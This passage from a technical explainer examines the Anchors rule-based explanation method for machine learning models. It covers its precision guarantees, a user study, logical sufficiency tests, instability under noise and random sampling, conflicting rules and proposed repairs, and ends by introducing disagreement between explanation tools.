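For the declined applicant, with both features at 2, suppose the tool cuts each feature into tenths. Both values are in the top tenth, which starts at 1.28, so the first round has two candidate rules. Under "loan amount above 1.28", every perturbation leads to a decline. Under "repayment above 1.28", the loan amount comes from a random row, and only 16% of perturbations lead to a decline. After ten perturbations each, the rules might have ten and two declines. The loan rule's lower bound is then 0.74 and the repayment rule's upper bound is 0.58, so the tool picks the loan rule. It takes 59 perturbations without an exception for that rule's lower bound to pass 0.95. The tool then returns "if loan amount is above 1.28, decline",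 with 100% precision and 10% coverage. For a rule with 96% precision, the same check would take about 2,700 perturbations.

The search fails with quartiles. The top bin starts at 0.67, and the bank approves loan amounts up to 1, so "loan amount above 0.67" has a precision of only 63%. Adding the repayment doesn't help, because the formula ignores it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule matching the input exactly is always a valid anchor, but a rule made of bins can't match it exactly. Alibi, Seldon's library of explanation tools, uses quartiles by default, according to Seldon's *anchor tabular*. If no rule reaches the threshold, the software returns one that falls short, according to Seldon's guide to the method. Users should therefore check the reported precision instead of assuming it is at least 0.95.

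Alibi's other defaults are also looser than the paper's. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module* lists a δ of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.15 and a beam of one candidate, which makes the search greedy, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*. Ribeiro and colleagues decided against a greedy search because it can't undo a poor choice and because it looks for short rules instead of directly maximising coverage.

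### The user study

The best evidence for rules is an experiment with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They looked at ten predictions of a model, saw one explanation and then a second, and tried to predict the model's output on new cases. They were asked to make a prediction only if very confident, and could otherwise answer "I don't know". Two of the models used tabular data, one on income and one on reoffending, and another answered questions about two photographs. Each cell of the table gives the share of the students' predictions that were correct and, in brackets, the share of cases for which they made a prediction.

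| Explanations seen | Income | Reoffending | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% (79.6%) | 83.1% (63.5%) | 61.5% (39.8%) | 68.4% (30.8%) |
| One from LIME | 68.3% (89.2%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 76.3% (54.2%) |
| One anchor | 100% (43.1%) | 97.8% (24.6%) | 93.0% (31.9%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

People who saw an anchor rarely made a wrong prediction, because they made no prediction when the rule didn't apply. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income data compared with 28.5 for LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

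People gave fewer answers with anchors than with LIME. Multiplying the two percentages for the income data gives about 61% of cases predicted correctly and 28% wrongly with LIME, against 43% and none with an anchor. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. On the reoffending data, one LIME explanation gave the same accuracy as one anchor and more than twice as many answers. After a second explanation, accuracy fell to 72.9% with LIME but was 95.8% with anchors. On the income data, LIME did slightly better after two explanations, with 89.9% against 87.4%. Swings this large suggest that the study was too small to settle the comparison for any one dataset, but people answered less often with anchors in all four columns.

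### What the 95% refers to

A rule's precision is measured on the tool's perturbations, which can differ from real cases. Suppose the bank adds an exception to its model that approves anyone with a repayment above 1.75, the highest 4%, because such borrowers tend to be wealthy. An applicant with both features at 1.7 just misses the exception, so the bank declines the loan. To test "if loan amount is above 1.28, decline", the tool takes repayments from random rows, and only 4% of those are above 1.75. The rule therefore has a precision of 96% and qualifies as an anchor. But real applicants with large loans tend to have large repayments too. Of those with a loan amount above 1.28, 39% have a repayment above 1.75, so the rule holds for only 61% of them.

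The tool can also make the opposite error and reject a rule that holds for almost all the real applicants it covers. If the exception were for repayments below average, half the perturbations would break the rule and the tool would reject it, even though fewer than one in 10,000 real applicants with such a large loan would qualify for that exception.

In practice the gap may be small. Ribeiro and colleagues trained three types of model on each of three tabular datasets and applied the anchors to unseen test rows. The average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and was below 95% in two of the nine combinations. People who applied LIME's weights to every test row would have been right 66% to 81% of the time. These are averages over many explanations, so individual rules could have done much worse.

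Precision is an average over everything the rule covers, so it doesn't necessarily describe the area around the input. The applicant at 1.7 would get the loan with a repayment of 1.76, and a third of real applicants with the same loan amount do get it. The exceptions are only 4% of the perturbations, but they lie right next to this applicant. Someone who concluded from the rule that repayment doesn't matter would miss the easiest way to change the decision.

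The guarantee also applies only to the label, not the score. Under the bank's original formula, the rule "loan amount above 1.28" covers both an applicant predicted at 33 days, just over the limit, and one predicted at 50. A long rule sometimes indicates a close call. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model gave a person a 57% probability of a high income, and the anchor needed nine conditions. But a short rule doesn't show that the decision was clear-cut, since the applicant at 33 days gets the same one-condition rule as everyone else in the top tenth.

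An anchor covers only the inputs that satisfy it. If the declined applicant reduces the loan amount from 2 to 1.2, the rule no longer applies, but the prediction is 32 days and the bank still declines. So an anchor gives a sufficient condition for the decision, and an applicant who treats it as a list of things to change may still be declined after changing them.

A precision of 95% is also less impressive when one label is very common. If the bank declined only predictions above 37.5 days, it would approve 96% of applicants, and the empty rule, which has no conditions, would qualify as an anchor for every approval. Seldon's guide describes such empty anchors as typical of very imbalanced data. Ribeiro's team trained their tabular models on balanced data, which makes empty anchors less likely. On other data, a rule's precision is hard to interpret without the empty rule's precision for comparison.

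### Text: replacing words with a placeholder

For text, the usual software doesn't make the perturbations that the 2018 paper describes. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) examined the official code and found that, by default, it replaces each word outside the rule with probability one half, using a fixed placeholder for an unknown word. The official release lacked the option to substitute similar words, although users could opt for replacements from a language model. The default code also looks for the shortest qualifying rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, because measuring coverage can be slow and requires a collection of documents.

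A worked example in Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* shows how much the replacements matter. The model, a logistic regression on word counts, gives a negative label to a review that calls a film "visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid". The threshold is 0.95 throughout.

| How the tool replaces words | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | flashy | 0.99 |
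| Similar words | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| The 20 most similar words, closest ones favoured | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| Language model, all words at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| Language model, one word at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

Replacing a word with an unknown placeholder is the same as deleting it for a model that counts words. The first set of perturbations therefore never adds a positive word to the review, and "flashy" alone seems to ensure a negative prediction. Realistic replacements can add positive words. When the language model changed "emotionally vapid" to "deeply imaginative", the prediction became positive, although "flashy", "exercise" and "opaque" were still there. The precision of 0.99 is correct for reviews with words missing, but we can infer almost nothing from it about other reviews that contain "flashy". Each row comes from one run,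 so some of the differences between the rules may be due to chance.

### Testing rules with logic

An anchor tolerates some exceptions. A stricter test is whether a rule is logically sufficient, meaning that every possible input that satisfies it gets the same prediction. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes a way to check this for boosted trees. The method writes the model as logical and arithmetic constraints, in which each path through a tree fixes that tree's score and the scores for each class add up. It then adds the rule and the requirement that the prediction be different, and runs a solver on the combined constraints. If the solver proves that they can't all hold, the rule is sufficient. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample.

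Their small example is a model that sorts animals into seven classes with seven trees, each of which tests one feature. For a pit viper, Anchors returned "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore reptile". A toad in the dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The toad has no tail, which gives "amphibian" a score of 0.0079, and it isn't venomous, which gives "reptile" a score of −0.0445. The anchor is also faulty because two of its four conditions, no hair and no teeth, involve features that the model doesn't use.

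In the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues used five datasets and models with 50 trees per class. They explained every distinct row and checked each rule. The table also gives the average number of conditions in an anchor and in a sufficient rule from which no condition can be dropped.

| Dataset | Anchors that were not sufficient | Conditions in the anchor | Conditions in a sufficient rule |
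|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The lending model is the exception because one or two features usually determine its prediction. When a prediction depends on many features, a rule with two or three conditions almost always fails for some inputs.

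LIME gave insufficient explanations less often than Anchors on the other four datasets, at rates of 61.3% on the income data and 85.3% on German credit, but the comparison favours LIME. Longer lists of features are more likely to be sufficient, and Ignatiev's team set the length of LIME's lists to match a rule they already knew to be sufficient, whereas Anchors determined the length of its own rules.

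### Did Anchors ever promise this?

These failure rates are compatible with the precision figures because an anchor fails the logical test if it has a single exception among millions of possible inputs. For boosted trees on the recidivism data, Ribeiro and colleagues measured an average precision of 94.8% on test rows, while Ignatiev's team, with a smaller model, found that 99.4% of anchors had a counterexample. The definition of an anchor allows up to 5% exceptions, so a defender can fairly object that the logical test is stricter than the definition.

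However, the paper's wording is stronger than its definition. It states that with an anchor, "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter" (quoted in Marques-Silva, 2023, *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*). Taken literally, this is a claim of logical sufficiency, and the solver refutes it for most of the rules tested. That result doesn't refute the weaker claim that the rules usually hold, which has to be tested by counting exceptions. Marques-Silva cites earlier work that estimated how often such explanations are wrong, and describes the rate as significant.

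Another reply is that many counterexamples could never occur. A solver treats every combination of values as possible, so it may refute an anchor with an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested how much this matters. They extracted if-then rules that held without exception in the training data, such as "if husband, then married", and barred the solver from using inputs that broke them. The table gives the average share of anchors that were sufficient across 62 versions of 24 datasets.

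| Model | All inputs allowed | Inputs that break known rules excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Binarised neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

The objection is largely right, since most of the anchors that failed the original test failed only on inputs that conflict with the training data. More than a quarter still failed when those inputs were excluded. The true share could be higher, because the test excluded any input that breaks a rule with no exceptions in the training data, and such a rule can have exceptions elsewhere. Yu and colleagues report that new rows satisfied the average rule more than 99% of the time, but they used nearly 2,000 rules per dataset. If 0.9% of new rows break each rule, an average new row breaks about 18 of them, so some of the inputs that the solver had to ignore were real cases.

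SHAP scored higher than Anchors in the same test. For boosted trees, 94% of its explanations were sufficient once impossible inputs were excluded. Yu's team turned each SHAP result into a list of all the features that pushed towards the prediction, which is often much longer than an anchor. A list of every feature would score 100%, so the comparison is of little use unless the explanations are similar in length.

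Impossible combinations are less of an issue if the test allows only limited changes to the input. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on neural networks that classify images. They fixed the pixels in the explanation, let the others vary within a set distance of their original values, and used a verification program to check whether the prediction could change. On 100 images from each dataset, Anchors' explanations were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 3% of small photographs and 17% of traffic signs. For SIS, another method that samples inputs to find a sufficient set of pixels, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%.

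This result is harder to attribute to unrealistic inputs such as unmarried husbands, but the test still searches for the worst case. Small, carefully chosen changes to many pixels can change a neural network's prediction, and random sampling is unlikely to find them. The low scores therefore partly reflect how fragile the networks are. They are more relevant to someone who worries about deliberate manipulation or needs a safety guarantee than to someone who wants to know what usually happens.

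### Checking a rule

The most useful check is to measure precision on real rows.

1. Take rows that neither the model's training nor the explanation tool has used.
2. Keep those that satisfy the rule.
3. Run the model on them and calculate the share that get the same prediction as the original input.
4. Compare this share with the precision that the tool reported, and with the share of all held-out rows that get this prediction.

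In the example with the exception for large repayments, the tool would report 96%, but the figure on the held-out rows would be 61%, which shows that the perturbations were unrealistic. The check needs only the model's predictions, so it also works on rows with unknown outcomes, such as those of recent applicants whose loans are still running.

Checking the precision of a rule with low coverage takes a lot of data. Even if no held-out row breaks the rule, it takes 59 matching rows to show with 95% confidence that the precision is above 95%. A rule that covers 10% of applicants therefore needs about 590 rows. For the neural network on the recidivism data, the average anchor covered 1.1% of the test rows, so checking a rule with that coverage would take over 5,000 rows. With 1,000 rows there would be about 11 matches, and even if the rule held for all of them, they would show with 95% confidence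 only that the precision is above 76%.

High precision on real rows doesn't prove that the model uses the features in the rule. Under the bank's original formula, "if repayment is above 1.28, decline" holds for 93% of real applicants, because large repayments go with large loans. The rule's precision was 16% on the tool's own perturbations, which separate the two features. Precision on real rows measures how well the rule predicts the decision, while precision on perturbations tests whether the model responds to the feature, which is the same difference as between conditional and interventional credit. A rule with high precision on both is the most trustworthy. Seldon describes a sampler that draws training records with the values the rule requires. Using it would bring the reported precision closer to that on real rows.

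An average can hide a cluster of exceptions, so counterexamples are also worth looking for. The easiest place to look is the data. A search for animals that satisfy the pit viper's rule but belong to another predicted class would have found the toad. Seldon's guide explains that Alibi also saves some of the perturbations that satisfied the rule but changed the prediction. If the real rows closest to the input include exceptions, the rule is a poor explanation of that decision, whatever its overall precision. For the applicant at 1.7, checking those rows would quickly show that repayment matters.

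For boosted trees, a solver can determine whether any counterexample exists. On four of the five datasets in the 2019 experiment, the check took less than 0.2 seconds per rule on average, and on German credit it took 1.3 seconds. A user still has to judge whether a counterexample could occur in practice, for instance by comparing it with the nearest real rows. For neural networks, exact methods are much slower. Bassan and colleagues needed almost three hours on average to find a provably sufficient explanation for a traffic sign, while Anchors took 0.14 seconds.

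A solver can also repair a rule. Ignatiev and colleagues start with every feature of the input and try dropping one at a time, beginning with those outside the anchor and keeping any that the prediction needs. For the pit viper, the repaired rule is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail", which excludes the toad and every other exception. The repaired rule is longer and covers fewer cases. On German credit, sufficient rules had nine conditions on average, and few applicants will match a rule that long. A bank that needs a short reason might do better to keep the original anchor, report its precision on real applicants and list the known exceptions.

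## Why anchor rules change under small perturbations

A list of a rule's exceptions is useful only if the tool would return the same rule again. Anchors can return a different rule when run again for the same applicant, or for another applicant with almost the same figures, even when the model and its prediction don't change. This happens partly because the search is random and often finds several equally good rules. The fixed precision threshold and the intervals for numerical features also turn tiny differences in the data into different rules.

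### Random sampling and the 95% threshold

The tool estimates each candidate rule's precision from random perturbations, so the estimate varies between runs. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* lists defaults of 100 initial perturbations and no fixed random seed. Estimating a precision of 0.95 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² perturbations, or about 1,800. The table gives the chance that a rule's observed precision is at least 0.95.

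| True precision | 100 perturbations | 1,000 perturbations | 10,000 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 44% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.96 | 79% | 95% | 100% |

The bank that approves anyone with a repayment above 1.75 declines an applicant with a loan amount of 1.4 and a repayment of 1.2. The rule "if loan amount is above 1.28, decline" has a true precision of 96%, but there is a 21% chance that the first 100 perturbations contain six or more exceptions. The rule then seems less precise than required, so the tool might add "and repayment is at most 1.28", which raises the precision to 100%. If the tool stopped after 100 perturbations, two runs would return different rules a third of the time.

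The original anchors method keeps sampling until it reaches a set confidence level, which makes it less likely to misjudge whether a rule meets the precision threshold but can take very long. Confirming that a rule with 95.1% precision exceeds a 95% threshold takes about 280,000 perturbations, roughly a hundred times as many as for a rule with 96% precision. Software that stops earlier accepts or rejects such borderline rules partly by chance.

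With a fixed precision threshold, a small edit to the text can change the rule even without sampling error. Lopardo and colleagues studied a model that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The text version of Anchors replaces each word outside the rule half the time, so a word that occurs m times survives at least once with probability 1 − 1/2ᵐ. If the review contains "very" four times, the rule "good" has a precision of 93.75%, which is below the 95% threshold, so the anchor needs both words. Adding a fifth "very" raises the precision to 96.9%, so "good" is enough by itself and "very" drops out of the rule. The default software usually did the same in 100 runs.

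The search can also pick up words that don't affect the model's predictions. In another 100 runs, "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors, even though the logistic regression being explained gave it a weight of zero. Lopardo and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the tool checks every rule and uses exact precisions, because the same rule without the word is shorter and equally precise.

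### Ties and the stability theorem

Several rules are often about equally good. With Alibi's default tolerance of 0.15, the search can choose a candidate with a precision of 0.80 over one with 0.90. Because the search is greedy, that choice affects every later round.

To find out when the result is stable, Lopardo and colleagues analysed an exhaustive version of the text method. It takes all the rules that reach the threshold, keeps the shortest ones, and picks the most precise of those, choosing at random if there is still a tie. They proved that small errors in the precisions do not change the result under certain conditions. For a threshold of 0.95, these are:

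- The winning rule has a precision of at least 0.9875.
- Every other rule of the same length that reaches the threshold has a precision of at most 0.9625.
- Every estimate is off by less than 0.0125.

If the largest error is δ, a search that uses the estimated precisions and a threshold of 0.95 + δ finds the same winner. For a threshold of 1 − ε, the three numbers are 1 − ε/4, 1 − 3ε/4 and ε/4.

Suppose the largest error is 0.01, so the threshold rises to 0.96. A rule with a true precision below 0.95 can't have an estimated precision of 0.96, so no shorter rule is accepted. The winning rule's estimate is at least 0.9775 and the competing rules' estimates are at most 0.9725, so the same rule still wins.

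Meeting the third condition takes a lot of sampling. For an 11-word review, the average length in one of their datasets, their bound requires about 36,000 perturbations per rule to guarantee it with 95% confidence. For 133 words, the average in another dataset, it requires about 307,000.

But the second condition clearly fails in practice, and more sampling can't fix that. When a model is confident, many different words are each enough to keep its prediction, so several short rules have precisions close to 1. The official code in effect picks one of these rules at random instead of looking for the most precise.

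Lopardo and colleagues saw the effect with logistic regressions, for which their theory predicts the words an anchor should contain. On Yelp reviews, the average overlap (Jaccard index) between the predicted and actual words was 0.35. It was 0.80 for reviews that the model gave a probability below 0.75, where fewer rules qualify.

The theorem covers errors in the estimated precisions for a single input. It doesn't guarantee that two similar inputs get the same rule.

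### Interval edges

For tabular data, cutting features into intervals can also give similar inputs different rules. Suppose the bank uses its original formula and the tool cuts each feature into tenths, which puts edges at 0.84 and 1.28. Two applicants with almost the same loan amount can fall on opposite sides of an edge and get different rules.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
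| Loan amount | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Predicted days late | 32.9 | 32.7 |
| Decision | Decline | Decline |
| Most precise rule available | Loan amount above 1.28 | Loan amount above 0.84 |
| Precision | 100% | 79% |
| Coverage | 10% | 20% |

The first applicant gets a perfect rule. For the second, the condition "loan amount above 1.28" is false, and the next edge down is 0.84. A rule using that edge also covers many loans that the bank approves. Adding a condition on repayment doesn't help, so no rule reaches 95%. Seldon states that Alibi then returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that fell short, which may be even less precise than 79%. The difference between the two applicants' results comes entirely from where the tool put its edges, since nothing in the bank's model changes at 1.28.

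With many features, even slight noise often moves an input across an interval boundary. If a feature follows a bell curve and the tool divides it into quartiles, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves about 8% of inputs into a different interval. With 14 independent features, about 70% of inputs change interval in at least one feature. Each crossing changes the conditions available to the search, though not always the resulting rule.

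### Close calls and rare outcomes

Long rules have more conditions that can change. If each condition independently had a 95% chance of appearing again in a second run, a rule with ten conditions would stay the same only about 60% of the time.

Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives one reason for long anchors as the input being close to the model's decision boundary, where small changes in many features can flip the prediction, so the rule has to fix more of them. However, the Yelp results suggest that inputs near the boundary tend to have fewer ties between candidate anchors. Their long anchors may therefore have fewer alternatives than the short anchors of confident predictions.

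The other reason is a rare outcome, because the tool then takes most of the values it fills in from cases with the common outcome. Suppose the bank declined only applicants with both features in the top tenth, about 8% of applicants. A declined applicant's anchor then needs both conditions, because with only one, 90% of perturbations lead to approval. An approved applicant's anchor needs only one condition, such as "loan amount at most 1.28".

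### How many different rules does noise produce?

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, measured this instability for random forests trained on three datasets. They took 100 test inputs from each dataset and made 50 copies of every input, adding random noise too small to change the prediction. They then counted how many different rules Anchors and their own method, minimal sufficient rules, each gave for an input and its copies.

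| Dataset | Different rules from Anchors | Different rules from their method |
|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Nhanesi (health survey) | 6.83 | 1.1 |
| Attrition (employees who leave) | 14 | 1.13 |

On Compas, Anchors gave an average of 7 different rules per input without noise and 10 with noise. The randomness of the search was therefore enough to produce most of the variety.

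The noise may also have been more disruptive than it looks. Many features in data like Compas, such as the number of earlier offences, are whole numbers, and their quartiles usually are too. If a bin edge is at 2 and a person has exactly 2 offences, any noise, however small, creates copies with impossible values such as 2.01 offences and moves about half of them across the edge.

Amoukou and Brunel report standard deviations of 76, 139 and 58 for the Anchors counts, which can't be right. A count can't be much above 50, so with an average of 10 the standard deviation can be at most about 19. The reported figures are probably variances. The paper also lists the lengths of the anchors on Nhanesi, and their variance is about 3.9, which matches the number it gives as their standard deviation.

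If so, the true standard deviations are about 9, 12 and 8 rules. Where the average is 6.83 rules and the standard deviation is 12, most inputs must have had only a few rules and some dozens. Lopardo and colleagues also found that instability was uneven. When they ran Anchors ten times on each restaurant review, the overlap with the words they had predicted did not vary for half the reviews.

The comparison deserves some caution because Amoukou and Brunel were testing Anchors against their own method. Their method also builds its rules from a random forest, so it was well suited to the models in the test. Still, the averages for Anchors are far too high to be due to chance in the 100 inputs, and the result without noise doesn't depend on the comparison at all.

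A further example added 100 features of random noise to the two features of the half-moons data and reversed the label whenever the first noise feature was positive, so only three of the 102 features mattered. The anchors had ten conditions on average, and 48% of the features in them were irrelevant.

Amoukou and Brunel chose two points that were close in the two half-moons features. Each point got a five-condition anchor, and the two anchors shared only one condition. They take this as a sign of instability, but the points may have been far apart in the other 100 features, so the example is better evidence that Anchors picks up irrelevant features.

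### Rules that contradict each other

Unstable rules can also conflict. If one anchor predicts "decline" and another predicts "approve", an applicant who satisfies both gets two contradictory answers. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to find such conflicts. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) finds them by using a solver to check whether any input can satisfy both rules in each pair with different predictions.

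They repeated the original paper's experiments on three datasets with four types of model. Some pairs conflicted in all 12 combinations.

| Dataset | Lowest share of conflicting pairs | Highest share of conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 0.25% (random forest) | 7.81% (logistic regression) |
| Lending | 1.07% (neural network) | 9.38% (logistic regression) |
| Adult (income) | 3.27% (random forest) | 7.86% (logistic regression) |

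For boosted trees on the income data, only 4.03% of the pairs conflicted, but that was 3,195 pairs among 565 rules, so the average rule conflicted with 11 others.

On the lending data, logistic regression and the random forest had nearly the same test accuracy, 83.5% and 83.6%, but conflict rates of 9.38% and 1.18%. This doesn't fit well with Siala and colleagues' suggestion that more accurate models have fewer conflicts.

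The solver ruled out inputs in which a feature is both equal to 17 and above 30, but it did not rule out unrealistic combinations of features. A conflict therefore means that some possible input satisfies both rules, though perhaps no real case does.

The definition of an anchor also allows some overlap between two rules with different predictions. The model gives each case in the overlap only one prediction, so each is an exception to at least one of the rules. If both rules have 95% precision on the same set of applicants, the overlap can be at most 5% of the applicants covered by the first rule plus 5% of those covered by the second.

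In the earlier example of the bank with an exception for large repayments, the rule "if loan amount is above 1.28, decline" covers 10% of applicants. If the tool has a bin edge at 1.75, it can also return "if repayment is above 1.75, approve", which covers 4%. If both rules had at least 95% precision on real applicants, they would overlap on at most 0.7% of applicants. They actually overlap on 3.9%, because large loans usually have large repayments, so at least one rule must have a precision below 95%. The first rule holds for only 61% of the real applicants it covers.

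### Detecting unstable anchors

A user can test for these problems in five steps.

1. Explain the same input about 20 times with different random seeds and record how often each rule appears.
2. Add small, realistic noise to the input, discard any copies whose prediction changes, and explain the rest. Whole-number features should stay whole numbers. If the rules vary no more than in the first step, the search is responsible, not the noise.
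3. Repeat the first step with different intervals, such as tenths instead of quartiles.
4. Compare the rules by the conditions they share and by the held-out rows they cover.
5. Collect the rules for many inputs, look for pairs with different predictions that can apply to the same input, and count the real rows that satisfy both.

For the first two steps, the chance that two runs produce the same rule is more informative than the number of different rules, which Amoukou and Brunel report. Suppose 50 runs produce ten different rules. Two randomly chosen runs agree 67% of the time if one rule appears 41 times and the others once each, but only 8% of the time if each rule appears five times.

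Counting only identical rules can also exaggerate the differences. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) used five different seeds to train a text classifier that generates its own rules. On Yelp reviews, rules from different seeds shared 90% of their conditions on average, but only 71% of the rules were identical.

In the fourth step, comparing two rules by their conditions can give a very different result from comparing them by the real applicants they cover. The table gives both Jaccard indices for the rule "loan amount above 1.28" and each of three others.

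| Other rule | Shared conditions | Shared applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount above 1.28 and repayment above 0.25 | 0.50 | over 0.99 |
| Loan amount above 1.28 and repayment at most 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Loan amount above 0.84 | 0 | 0.50 |

The extra condition in the table's first rule excludes almost no real applicants, because nearly everyone with such a large loan has a repayment above 0.25. The extra condition in the second rule excludes most of them. Two rules can also cover the same people without sharing any conditions. In census data, for example, "husband" and "married and male" describe practically the same group.

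If two rules cover the same rows, they are equivalent on real cases, and someone who uses them only to predict the model's output can ignore the difference. But the difference matters to someone who wants to know which features the model uses. "Husband" suggests that the model uses family role, and "married and male" suggests that it uses sex.

The third step should therefore check whether the new intervals change which rows a rule covers, since some change in wording is inevitable. An anchor that reads "above 1.28" with deciles and "above 1.3" with rounded interval edges is stable for practical purposes.

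The fifth step doesn't need a solver if the rules consist of simple ranges. Two such rules can apply to the same input if their ranges overlap for every feature that appears in both. Even with a solver, Siala and colleagues needed at most 11 seconds to check all the pairs of rules for a model.

### Minimal sufficient rules

Amoukou and Brunel replace both the random search and the fixed intervals. Their starting point is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in a set S are known:

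P( f(X) = f(x), given that X has the same values as x for the features in S )

A set of features is a sufficient explanation if this probability is at least some threshold, such as 0.9, and no smaller subset also qualifies. The sufficient explanations with the fewest features are minimal. To turn such a set into a rule, the method looks for the largest range of values around the input where the probability is at least 0.9 at every point. An anchor only has to meet its threshold on average.

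The method estimates these probabilities with a random forest. It follows both branches at a split on an unknown feature, and takes the edges of the final rule from the forest's splits. For the applicants with loan amounts of 1.29 and 1.27, a good forest would give the same rule, "loan amount above 1, decline". The method also uses no random search, so a second run with the same forest gives the same result.

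On the three datasets, the rules were also at least as accurate on unseen cases as anchors (95% to 97%, compared with 92% to 96%) and had somewhat higher coverage. Amoukou and Brunel's description of anchors as much longer is true of the longest ones, which had more than ten conditions on every dataset, but the average lengths were close. On Attrition, anchors were shorter on average, with 0.82 conditions against 1.15.

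Ties and the hard threshold can still make explanations unstable. In a simulated lung cancer dataset, one patient had five sufficient explanations, with estimated probabilities between 0.9006 and 0.9263. A slightly different forest could have pushed several of them below the 0.9 threshold. To avoid choosing between them, Amoukou and Brunel report how often each feature appears across all the sufficient explanations. Coughing appeared in four of the five and smoking in two. This is a good way to handle ties, and users of Anchors could do the same with the rules from repeated runs.

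A bigger drawback is that the probability is conditional, so an explanation can include a feature that the model doesn't use. For the declined applicant with both features at 2, loan amount is a sufficient explanation with a probability of 100%. Monthly repayment alone also qualifies, with a probability of 99.8%, because almost everyone with such a large repayment has a loan amount above 1. By the method's definition, each feature appears in half of the minimal explanations, although the method wouldn't find the second one with a forest that never splits on repayment. The rules are stable, but like conditional Shapley values, they describe the data as well as the model.

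### Better intervals and reused rules

A less drastic repair keeps Anchors but chooses better intervals. Lopardo and colleagues describe a 2020 version by Delaunay and colleagues that looks for the smallest number of intervals needed to separate the classes. If the classes are the bank's decisions, the natural edge is at a loan amount of 1. Both applicants from the interval example then get the rule "loan amount above 1", with 100% precision and 16% coverage. Applicants at 0.99 and 1.01 would still get different rules, but this change is faithful to the model because their decisions also differ. The repair works less well if the right edge for one feature depends on another feature, and it doesn't address ties or random sampling.

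*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) takes rules from the paths of a decision tree, which can be the model itself or a surrogate for it. The tree's splits set the edges of the rules' conditions, so the tool needs no separate intervals. A condition can also combine features, for example by requiring the sum of two temperatures to be between 0 and 100. If the tree is a surrogate, the rules are only as good as its match with the model, and training it on new random perturbations may change its splits.

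Reusing earlier rules might also make explanations of similar inputs more alike. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reuses rules to make Anchors faster. Whenever it explains an input from scratch, it saves an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8. For a new input, it finds the most similar earlier one, replaces each condition in the saved rule with the closest match in the new input, and adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

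For a sentiment classifier based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model, this cut the average time per explanation from 513 to 59 seconds. Precision was almost the same as with ordinary Anchors. Average coverage fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09, and the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions.

Yu, Liu and Zhang did not test stability, and reusing saved rules could make anchors more or less stable. Similar inputs would often start from the same saved rule, which should make their anchors more alike. But the saved rules depend on which inputs the tool has already explained. The declined applicant might get one rule if the bank explains that case first and another if it comes after a hundred others, and fixing the random seed wouldn't prevent this. The longer rules also have more conditions that can change. A fair test would be to explain the same inputs in several random orders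 and compare both the conditions and the rows covered.

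## How to check an explanation, and what no check can show

Running a tool on the same inputs in different orders, or with different random seeds, checks only whether its own explanations are consistent. Many data scientists also check whether a second tool agrees. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one tool on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree.

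### Disagreement between tools

The interviewees mostly compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign. They rarely compared the numbers, because LIME's weights and SHAP's credits have different meanings. Krishna's team based six scores on these comparisons. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both explanations, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if position and sign both match. The other two scores compare whole rankings, one using Spearman's correlation and the other the share of feature pairs in the same order.

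The team compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four tools that use the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. The data were Compas (4,937 defendants, seven features), German Credit (1,000 applicants, 20 features), news sentences and photographs. The team gave each tool that relies on sampling enough samples that adding more barely changed its results, so sampling noise can't account for much of the disagreement.

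For a neural network trained on Compas, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On the news sentences, most pairs ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On the photographs, rank correlations ranged from 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP to 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

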